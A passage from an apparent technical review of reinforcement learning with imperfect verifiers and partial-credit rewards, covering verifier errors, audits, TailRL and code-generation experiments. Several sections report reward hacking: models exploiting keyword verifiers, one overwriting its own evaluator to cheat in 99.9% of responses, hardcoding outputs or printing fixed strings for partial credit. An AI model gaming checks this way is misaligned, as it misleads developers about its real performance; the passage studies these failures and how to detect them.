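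The proof assumes exact gradients and no false negatives. The condition applies only to the policy at one moment, because the scores change during training. In simulations with a simple policy, correctness rose when 10% of accepted responses were initially wrong, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues built errors into an otherwise exact verifier to see which errors a policy would exploit. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimals, and exact rewards raised the pass rate on this task from about 0.2 to about 0.9. Random errors only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

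Systematic false positives were more harmful. In one experiment, the verifier also accepted answers within a fixed relative distance of the correct one. By about step 50, it accepted nearly all of the model's wrong answers. Because almost every response earned a reward, the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy stopped improving. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer made the verifier strictly more accurate but led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate the answer.

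Gupta and Joshi give the final pass rates for other runs, in which the verifier accepted any response that contained a certain keyword. With an exact verifier, the pass rate reached 85.6%. When the keyword was a polite opening word, the pass rate levelled off at 64.3%, because the model added the word to responses that still contained mostly sound arithmetic. When the keyword was the name of a programming language, the pass rate fell to 0.6%. The model had started writing code it could not run and making up the output.

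To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate what they call conditional advantage. They score each response with the exact verifier, compute its advantage within its group, and average this over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means these responses are better than average. Common triggers led to collapse when the value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers could spread along with correct answers when the value was positive, but tended to disappear before they did any damage when it was negative.

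A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate later in training. If a keyword appears in 1% of wrong responses, the false-positive rate from this source is 1% and D is close to 1. Once every response contains the keyword, the verifier accepts everything and D is 0. The derivation for random errors still holds for errors of that kind at each point in training, but it treats D as a property of the verifier, while here D also depends on the policy.

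Even very common false negatives did not cause collapse. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive text that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. This works only if the verifier still accepts correct answers in some form. If it rejects every answer in a subject, the policy cannot learn that subject from it.

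Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact verifier every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Exploitation of real verifiers

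The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. In a test on fixed data, fine-tuning raised the share of these answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. But the fine-tuned model was a worse source of reward. The policy found patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted, so the reward kept rising while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses did not. The best accuracy in that run was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the model before fine-tuning. Verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning wrongly accepted such patterns much less often.

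A model can also learn to exploit the verifier in nearly all of its outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model judge in which 94% of the outputs became the same content-free phrase. In another study, five of the ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. In a programming task where a model could overwrite its own evaluator, it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems.

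Not every policy learns to exploit a loophole in the verifier. When Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models a test program they could alter, only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. In another experiment, they first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

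Zhang studied the effect of training with ordinary weak tests, and registered his main hypotheses and analyses in advance. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct by GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five runs under each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 additional tests per task. Everything else was the same. He then scored both sets of models with the more extensive tests on 292 other tasks.

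The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the models trained on them did only 0.20 points worse on the new tasks. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance. He also examined all 2,821 rewarded responses that failed the additional tests. Only 47.6% were actually wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of faults in the additional tests or because of time limits.

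The errors did not spread during training. In two other model families, each trained in three runs of 800 steps, the share of groups where every rewarded program was a false positive did not grow, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them. Most of the wrong outputs also appeared in samples from the untrained models. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different.

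This probably explains why Zhang's results differ so much from those with keywords. A policy that learns a keyword can use it on every problem, but a wrong program that happens to pass one task's three weak tests does not help with the next task. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn a shortcut that works across many tasks, and Zhang limits his conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

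### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Whether a response counts as a false positive depends on what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the developer wants sound reasoning, a correct final answer that rests on faulty reasoning is a false positive. A checker that looks only at final answers then has a much higher false-positive rate than you would expect from its 99% precision. Wen and colleagues found many correct answers with faulty reasoning even after training.

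A model can exploit these errors when one shortcut works on many problems. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time. Training favours reasoning if working through the problem succeeds 60% of the time, but favours guessing if it succeeds only 10% of the time. In the second case, accuracy rises from 10% to 25% as the model stops reasoning. This matters in practice because training sets such as DeepSeek-R1's include multiple-choice questions.

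Helff and colleagues observed a shortcut of this kind on logic puzzles. The models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the response labelled each example correctly. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

A developer can add a model that scores the individual steps, but that model is another verifier and makes its own errors. In one study, 43% of the reward gained by training against such a model disappeared when the researchers reworded the responses. In another, using such a model to reward whole responses cut a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. A safer method used the step scores only when every response in the group had a wrong final answer.

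### Detecting and correcting accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, detect exploitable verifier errors from the records of a training run if those records contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. Two possible worlds could have the same verifier, but in one, every response it accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. With the same random choices, the policy samples the same responses in both worlds, the verifier returns the same rewards and training makes the same updates. The two records are identical, so no analysis of them can tell the worlds apart.

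By the same argument, no method that uses only these records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. The records don't rule out the possibility that the responses it suppresses are the correct ones. A KL penalty has the same limitation. But a developer usually knows more than the verifier checks. Someone who reads a response consisting of an empty phrase can see that it does not solve the problem, which cannot be determined from the records alone.

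Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which establish whether some of the accepted responses are correct. Their method uses the errors found to estimate how each parameter affects the probability of an accepted error. It then changes the parameters to lower this probability, after removing any part of the change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error, so lowering the second in this way raises the first by the same amount.

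The guarantee holds only if the correction outweighs the reward and the audits cover every kind of accepted error the policy produces. Auditing a random sample can be enough in practice. If each accepted response has a one in four chance of an audit, each error found counts four times, which gives the right correction on average but with more noise.

They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits by given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying it earned the reward. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they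 audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. In the three-outcome example, equal starting shares of correct responses and accepted errors would have stayed equal, so copying the hint must have been easier for the network to learn than applying the rules.

Developers can also look for verifier errors before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This share predicted where false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On training tasks flagged by this check, false positives made up 46% of rewarded responses, compared with 2% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of the false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) recommends a similar check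 that gives a verifier deliberately wrong answers.

The usual approach for judges is to collect text that fools them and train them to reject it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this cut the average number of false positives in a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

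## What changes in the objective when answers can be partly correct

A program can pass six of its ten tests, and a click can land just beside the right button. A graded reward gives such a response a score between 0 and 1 instead of marking it wrong. This helps when no response in a group is fully correct, because two incorrect responses can get different scores and produce an update. But training then maximises the expected score rather than the probability of a fully correct response.

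With a binary reward, the pass rate p(x) completely describes the rewards that a policy earns on a prompt. With a graded reward, no single number does, because scores with the same average can be spread very differently. The full description is a curve. Let P(τ) be the probability that a response scores above the threshold τ. A response with score r exceeds every threshold from 0 up to r, a stretch of length r, so averaging over responses gives

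E[r] = ∫₀¹ P(τ) dτ.

Expected reward is therefore the area under the curve. With a binary reward, the curve is flat at height p, so the area is p.

### A safe policy and a risky one

Suppose policy A always scores 0.6 on a prompt, while policy B scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Policy A's curve is 1 for thresholds below 0.6 and 0 from 0.6 on. Policy B's curve is 0.5 throughout.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
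|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a fully correct response | 0 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a score above 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Expected squared score | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Expected best score in 8 attempts | 0.60 | 0.996 |

Policy A wins on expected score, but it never solves the problem.

When responses can only be wrong or correct, with rewards a and b, a policy with pass rate p has expected reward a + (b − a)p. Any choice with b above a therefore ranks policies by their pass rates. Changing a and b within that limit only shifts and rescales the objective, though rescaling also changes the relative strength of any KL penalty. With a third outcome, the ranking can depend on the reward values. Suppose wrong, partly correct and correct responses receive 0, v and 1. If policy A is always partly correct, and policy B is correct half the time and wrong otherwise, their expected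 rewards are v and 0.5, so A ranks higher exactly when v is above 0.5.

The verifier cannot determine what v should be, because the scale of partial credit is a value judgement. A translation with 60% of its sentences right may be worth more than half as much as a perfect one, while a payroll program that passes 60% of its tests may be worth nothing. Even a score that looks like a measurement, such as the fraction of tests a program passes, depends on this judgement. It assumes that every test matters equally and that passing the last test adds no more value than passing the first.

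On a single prompt, an unrestricted policy maximises any increasing scale by always giving a response with the highest possible score. The scale for partial credit matters when a policy cannot reliably find such a response and has to trade off a dependable partial answer against a risky attempt at a full one.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the scale of the scores matters even for an unrestricted policy. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its score, apart from a common factor. The probability of a fully correct response therefore grows by a factor of e^(0.4/β) relative to that of a response scoring 0.6, which is about 55 at β = 0.1. Squaring the scores first widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.64 and raises the factor to about 600.

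### Thresholds and convex scales

The simplest way to avoid judging partial credit is to choose a threshold and count every response above it as correct. That restores a binary reward, so the analysis of pass rates applies again. But a response just above the threshold earns as much as a perfect one.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, on a task where a network draws a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. They trained two versions of the network on a thresholded score, using the log-likelihood objective of MaxRL, and a third on the graded score, using their own method, TailRL. The table shows the approximate share of images on which the predicted box scored above each level.

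| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the score is above 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1 if the score is above 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Graded score | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each thresholded version matched the graded one at its own threshold and did worse at higher ones. More samples per image didn't help, because thresholding had removed the necessary information from the reward. A developer who only needs boxes above 0.75 loses nothing by using that threshold, at least on this task. On harder tasks, a high threshold brings back the problem of groups in which every response fails.

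A convex scale is a gentler option. It keeps partial credit but makes each further improvement worth more than the last, as squaring does. If g is an increasing scale with g(0) = 0, then

E[g(r)] = ∫₀¹ g′(τ) · P(τ) dτ,

so choosing a scale means choosing how much each threshold counts. Squaring gives threshold τ a weight of 2τ, which favours the high thresholds that policy A never reaches. With r^m as the scale, policy A earns 0.6^m and policy B still earns 0.5, so B wins once m is above about 1.36. As m grows, the expected reward approaches the probability of a perfect score. A concave scale such as √r works the other way and extends policy A's lead.

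### The best of k attempts

The expected best score in k attempts, known as max@k, is the graded counterpart of pass@k. The best of k independent responses fails to exceed τ only if all k do, so

max@k = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − P(τ))^k] dτ.

Policy A gets 0.6 for every k, and policy B gets 1 − 0.5^k, which is 0.75 at k = 2. The formula applies the pass@k transform, h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, at every threshold and adds up the results. The transform therefore changes the relative weight of thresholds within one prompt, just as it changes the relative weight of prompts under a binary reward. For this reason, the earlier argument that every increasing h defines the same problem on a single prompt fails for graded rewards.

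*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a response contributes to max@k only when it beats the other k − 1. The gradient multiplies each response's score vector by its expected improvement, the average amount by which its reward exceeds the best of k − 1 others, counting zero when it falls short. Walder and Karkhanis's estimator for graded rewards has this form, but its multipliers are never negative, which makes the gradient noisier than it needs to be. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline that makes the multipliers in each group add up to zero. The resulting advantage is the average best score among sets of k responses that include the response, minus the average best score among sets of k that leave it out.

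On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the baseline cut gradient variance by 77.4%. Pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.4% on that model and 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These gains show that a less noisy gradient estimate helps, but they are weak evidence about partial credit itself.

Independent samples from one policy are not always the best way to use k attempts. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that can take earlier attempts into account. In an example with two attempts, using policy A first and policy B second gives an expected best score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Using B twice gives 0.75, and sampling twice independently from a random mixture of the two policies gives at most 0.76.

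For binary rewards, maximising pass@k with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising the pass rate with a KL penalty whose strength depends on the prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this equivalence does not hold for max@k with graded rewards, where the effective strength also depends on the score of the individual response.

### Tail-Likelihood RL

Max@k requires a choice of k, and a threshold or convex scale requires a choice of its own. TailRL, published in September 2026, applies the logarithm at every threshold and averages the results:

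J = ∫₀¹ log P(τ) dτ.

With a binary reward, P(τ) equals the pass rate p at every threshold below 1, so J reduces to log p, the MaxRL objective. In general, the gradient weights each threshold τ by 1/P(τ), so the score levels that the policy rarely reaches get the largest weights.

The series that links MaxRL to pass@k, log P = −Σ (1 − P)^k/k, also links TailRL to max@k. Integrating (1 − P(τ))^k over the thresholds gives 1 − max@k, so

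J = Σ (max@k − 1)/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ….

The gradient is thus the same mixture as MaxRL's, with max@k in place of pass@k. Stopping the sum at k = T gives a truncated objective, which equals expected reward minus 1 when T = 1. For policy A, every max@k is 0.6, so the sum is −0.4 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T). For policy B, the sum is −(0.5 + 0.5²/2 + … + 0.5^T/T).

| T | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
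| 1 | −0.400 | −0.500 |
| 2 | −0.600 | −0.625 |
| 3 | −0.733 | −0.667 |
| 8 | −1.087 | −0.693 |
| No limit | −∞ | −0.693 |

The truncated objective ranks policy A above policy B for T = 1 and T = 2, and B above A from T = 3 onwards. The full objective gives A the worst possible value because A never scores above 0.6. A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the full objective is finite for it as long as some response would earn a full score.

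In practice, the size of the group sets T. For each threshold, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the responses that exceed it. A response with score r collects its share from every threshold below r:

weight of response i = ∫₀^(rᵢ) dτ / (number of responses in the group that score above τ).

In a group of four responses with scores of 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, three responses exceed the thresholds below 0.6, so each gets 0.6/3 = 0.2. Only the last exceeds the thresholds from 0.6 to 1, so it gets another 0.4. The weights are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to the best score in the group. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that with N responses these weights give an unbiased gradient for the objective truncated at T = N. As with MaxRL, subtracting the group's average lowers T to N − 1, so TailRL then favors policy B only with groups of at least four.

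The advantages for this group differ between methods. For TailRL, the table shows the centred weights multiplied by the group size, as required when the loss is averaged over the group.

| Method | Score 0 | Score 0.6 (each) | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −0.73 | +0.07 | +0.60 |
| GRPO | −1.54 | +0.14 | +1.26 |
| Max@2, with baseline | −0.13 | −0.13 | +0.40 |
| TailRL | −1.00 | −0.20 | +1.40 |

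RLOO and GRPO slightly reinforce the partly correct responses, while max@2 and TailRL make them less likely. Max@2 treats them no better than the complete failure here, so it loses the distinction that partial credit was meant to provide, but TailRL keeps that distinction.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a later paper, describes the same update as a form of imitation. The policy learns to imitate a mixture of sets of its own responses. Each set contains the responses that score above one threshold, and all the sets have equal weight. High-scoring responses appear in more of the sets and make up a larger share of the sets for high thresholds.

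TailRL still requires a value judgement. Ramasubramanian and colleagues present the uniform average over thresholds as a way to avoid another setting, but they also prove that any other weighting of the thresholds is equivalent to ordinary TailRL on a rescaled reward. Choosing the reward's scale therefore amounts to choosing the weights. If the developer squares the scores in the example, the truncated objective is higher for policy B even at T = 1.

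### Experiments with mazes, clicks and faster programs

The maze experiment tested whether TailRL can learn from very rare successes. The mazes and the model were the same size as in the MaxRL experiments, but the reward was graded. Half of the reward measured progress towards the goal. Only paths that reached the goal earned any of the other half, in proportion to the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. Only a shortest path scored 1, and walking into a wall scored 0.

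The experiment covered seven versions of the model, which initially found a shortest path in 0.012% to 0.83% of attempts. Each was trained for 5,000 steps with 16 responses per maze. Even the weakest versions learned with TailRL, but they did not learn reliably with GRPO or RLOO. The stronger versions learned well with all three methods, and the differences in first-try success narrowed. Training for max@k improved every version, but it raised first-try success less than TailRL did.

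Group size also mattered. In runs that started from a success rate of 0.024%, TailRL barely improved with four responses per maze but learned with 16. With 256 mazes per step, four responses per maze would initially produce about one shortest path every four steps, while 16 would produce about one per step. RLOO stayed at zero even with 256 responses per maze, although each early step should have included about 16 shortest paths. Those paths had too little weight against the many responses that earned partial credit.

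In the second experiment, vision-language models with three and seven billion parameters had to click on the right part of a screenshot. A click inside the target earned 1 point, closeness to its centre earned up to 1 more, and an answer in a readable format earned 0.5. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, TailRL and RLOO had similar first-try accuracy, but TailRL gained far more from repeated sampling. It matched RLOO's pass@1024 with eight samples on the smaller model and four on the larger. The team ran each method only once per model. To benefit from the extra samples, a user must also be able to recognise the right click among them.

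In the third experiment, the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, had to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. A rewrite that failed any test earned 0, and a correct one earned its speedup over the original, measured on a simulated processor to avoid timing noise. The policy could therefore always earn exactly 1 by copying the input, a safe but useless answer. Before training, 74.4% of the responses were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

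| Method | Average reward late in training | Average best speedup in 1,024 attempts on new programs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | just below 1 | 0.98 |
| RLOO | just below 1 | 0.96 |
| TailRL | 2.92 | 7.7 |

Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input program. More than 98% of their responses passed every test, and sample outputs matched the input exactly. TailRL's responses failed more often, but its successful rewrites were fast enough to nearly triple the average reward.

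This failure differs from the choice between policies A and B. Policy A has the higher expected score, whereas the copying policies did badly on expected reward, the quantity RLOO is meant to maximise. Early in training, a rewrite usually breaks the program and a copy never does, so the gradient makes copying more likely. Once every response is a copy, every advantage is zero, and no gradient moves the policy away from copying.

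TailRL would get stuck there too, but its weights make it less likely to reach that point. In a group of 16 with twelve failures, three copies and one program that runs three times as fast, RLOO gives the fast program 4.2 times the advantage of a copy, and TailRL gives it 33 times.

A graded reward measures quality only as well as its scale does, so the speedups deserve some caution. In one published example, TailRL's best rewrite ran 27 times as fast as the original but used the same algorithm. It mainly switched to simpler input and output functions and no longer cleared a table of a million entries before filling it in. Such a large speedup from these changes suggests that the test input was small, since on a long input the unchanged algorithm would take most of the time.

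### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers often want partial credit only to guide training, with full correctness still the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards along the way to help an agent learn, and shows exactly when the added rewards leave the original goal unchanged.

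Careless shaping can reward an agent for never finishing its task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper of the same name, describes an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start. In a simplified version, each step costs 1 point and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more points than one that reaches the goal.

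The cure is to charge for lost progress. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. In the bicycle example, a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained, and the round trip costs 2 points. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total over a whole attempt that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps. All the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

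total extra reward = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. This shaping therefore shifts every policy's value by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

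For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the potential might be the estimated chance that this text leads to a correct answer. A promising step then earns credit, and a mistake loses it. At the end, the potential returns to zero, which takes back whatever credit remains. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, in tasks with a single goal, a final potential of zero gives all attempts that miss the goal the same total.

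Credit for a partly correct final answer is therefore not potential-based shaping. It acts as a final potential that depends on the answer, so the term Φ(s_T) stays in the total reward. If only full correctness counts, policy A scores 0 and policy B scores 0.5. Partial credit raises A's score to 0.6, which puts it above B. Potential-based shaping could add 0.6 when policy A reached its partial solution, but would have to subtract 0.6 if the response ended there.

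*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a single bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best, and that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts. Similarly, rewarding each correct-looking line of reasoning could teach a model to write more lines.

Safe shaping also does less for commonly used algorithms such as RLOO and GRPO, which give every token in a response the same multiplier, calculated from the total reward. With γ = 1, shaping changes that total by −Φ(s₀), the same amount for every response to the prompt, so subtracting the group average removes the change. Shaping has an effect only if the algorithm credits each token with the rewards that come after it. The extra rewards from state s_t onwards then add up to −Φ(s_t), so the potential acts as a baseline that is updated as the response unfolds. This can reduce noise and help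 identify the step that went wrong. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for algorithms that learn the value of each action, shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates.

The guarantee covers a fixed potential. It needs further conditions when another model estimates the potential and the estimate changes during training, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains in its review of such methods.

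A developer who wants only full correctness can still use partial credit early in training and switch to a binary reward later, so that the run ends with the right objective. But the policy may have become policy A by then, with a pass rate of zero, and the binary reward would have nothing to reinforce.

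## What experiments with partial credit have found

Most experiments with partial credit have used programming tasks, because unit tests already provide a graded score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They rewarded some models only for programs that passed every test, and others for the share of tests that a program passed. They call this share the pass rate, but this report calls it the test fraction and keeps "pass rate" for the probability that a program is fully correct.

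### Test fraction against all tests passed

Li and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and a LeetCode collection, and tested them on 403 newer ones. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. To isolate the effect of the reward, they made one update per batch and used no KL penalty. All three models trained with GRPO, and one of them, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, also trained with RLOO. The results, in per cent, were:

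| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all tests | Pass@1, test fraction | Pass@16, all tests | Pass@16, test fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Distilled 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made little difference to pass@1, except on Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the score by two points. Pass@16 was about two points lower with partial credit in every row. Any one of these drops could be due to chance. In the first row, 15 test problems were solved only by the model trained on the all-tests reward and 8 only by the model trained with partial credit, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Four drops in the same direction are somewhat better evidence, though all four come from the same test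 problems.

Under GRPO, pass@1 rose faster at first when the reward was the fraction of tests passed, but the run that rewarded only passing all tests caught up. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that the lead may be larger under GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between partly correct programs while correct ones are still rare.

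Models trained with the two rewards also solved almost the same problems. For the distilled model trained with GRPO, the two versions had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems (both solved 2,650 at least once and both failed 774) and on 94% of the test problems. Partial credit did not lead to success on a large new set of problems, though two runs that start from the same model should overlap a great deal anyway.

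Li and colleagues then tried two refinements on the same model. One gave harder tests more weight and ended with a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. The other used the test fraction as the reward for the first 256 steps and the all-tests reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the all-tests reward throughout. Switching rewards avoided the loss in pass@16, but the faster start did not improve the final results.

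### How failing programs gain probability

Suppose four programs for one problem score 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.6 on its tests. None of them is correct. Their average score is 0.275, and the advantages are:

| Reward | Score 0 (each) | Score 0.5 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test fraction, RLOO | −0.37 | +0.30 | +0.43 |
| Test fraction, GRPO | −0.99 | +0.81 | +1.17 |

The all-tests reward does not change the policy. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed makes both partly correct programs more likely, although neither is usable. This helps if they lead to a correct program and hurts if they do not.

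Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, scaling down partial credit changes the advantages only in groups that also contain a correct program. In other groups the scaling cancels, so scores of 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.06 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.6.

Li and colleagues tested whether such updates lead towards correct programs. They took an early checkpoint from a run on the test fraction and found 392 problems where none of its 16 responses was correct but DeepSeek-R1 could supply a correct program. They made one small GRPO update on each group of responses, and the probability of the DeepSeek-R1 program hardly changed. When they added a rewritten version of that program to the group, the original program's probability rose noticeably under either reward.

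When researchers examined responses one at a time, they found that some updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled. One problem asks for each entry in a grid to be replaced by the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the entries into an enormous integer and then divided it by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to a correct solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Scoring by the fraction of tests passed therefore gives more credit to the first program, which would need a new algorithm, than to the second, which needs a small repair.

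To see how common this is, they had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failing programs into those that a small change could fix and those with a wrong approach, meaning the wrong algorithm, a shortcut or a method that was far too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 36.5% of those 318, the highest-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the highest-scoring fixable one. In 57.4% of all 392 groups, the update favoured at least one program with a wrong approach while it suppressed at least one fixable program. The 36.5% figure stayed between 29% and 37% when they changed the instructions or the judge, but the 57.4% figure fell to between 22% and 27% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, so it's uncertain how widespread the conflict is.

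Another weakness of the probe is that it tracks the probability of only one text, written by another model, while most problems have many correct programs. An update could raise the pass rate without making that text more likely. This probably happened at least some of the time, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why the test fraction sped up early learning.

### Credit for programs that merely run

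Partial credit is easier to exploit when a program can earn it without passing any tests. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write programs in less common languages such as Lua, Julia and Fortran. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 for a correct Lua program and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but printed the wrong output.

The model learned to earn the 0.2 without solving the problem. It often stated a draft answer and then wrote a program that only printed a fixed string such as "0". On 105 held-out problems from Codeforces, two runs with this reward reached a pass@1 of 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a run that rewarded only correct programs. On a Lua version of LiveCodeBench, the same two runs scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The second gap is less convincing because two other runs without partial credit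 scored 19.9% and 21.6% there.

A short calculation shows why the fixed string is so attractive. It earns 0.2 every time. Suppose an honest attempt is correct with probability p and crashes or runs out of time with probability e. It then earns

p + 0.2(1 − p − e),

which is more than 0.2 only if p is greater than e/4. If 40% of honest attempts crash, an honest attempt pays only when the pass rate is above 10%. Before training, Qwen3-4B's average on the Lua benchmark was 11%, so on many individual problems the fixed string must have been the better choice.

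Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had similar trouble with other intermediate rewards. When they rewarded any program that ran without errors, models tended to produce empty programs. When they rewarded programs that passed only the public tests, the ones shown in the problem statement, models tended to write the expected outputs into the code. They went back to rewarding only correct programs.

They found another way to start training when correct programs are extremely rare. For Fortran and OCaml, they collected faulty programs from the untrained model, had a stronger model turn the mistakes into a short list of advice, and put it in the prompt. A starting accuracy as low as 0.09% was then enough for learning to begin. With 128 programs per step, that is about one correct program every nine steps.

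*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) proposes a staged reward that gives much more partial credit. A program earns 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The fraction of tests it passes determines how much of the remaining 0.4 it earns. Sijwali and Saha designed the stages around the failures they saw. About a quarter of the failing programs in their benchmark printed nothing, often because of a missing print statement.

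With this scale, printing "0" earns at least 0.6. If we ignore credit for passing only some of the tests, an honest attempt earns more on average only when it is more likely to pass every test than to crash. Sijwali and Saha report that one of their trained models wrote valid Python for 60% of prompts, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one prompt out of 20. Two other trained versions wrote valid Python less often than the starting model. The study used 20 prompts and had no comparison run with a binary reward, so it provides little evidence about whether the stages helped.

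### Squared rewards

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report clear gains from partial credit. Their checker runs the tests in order and stops at the first failure, and the reward is the square of the share of all tests passed before that failure. A program that fails only the third of ten tests therefore earns (2/10)² = 0.04, even though its test fraction is 0.9.

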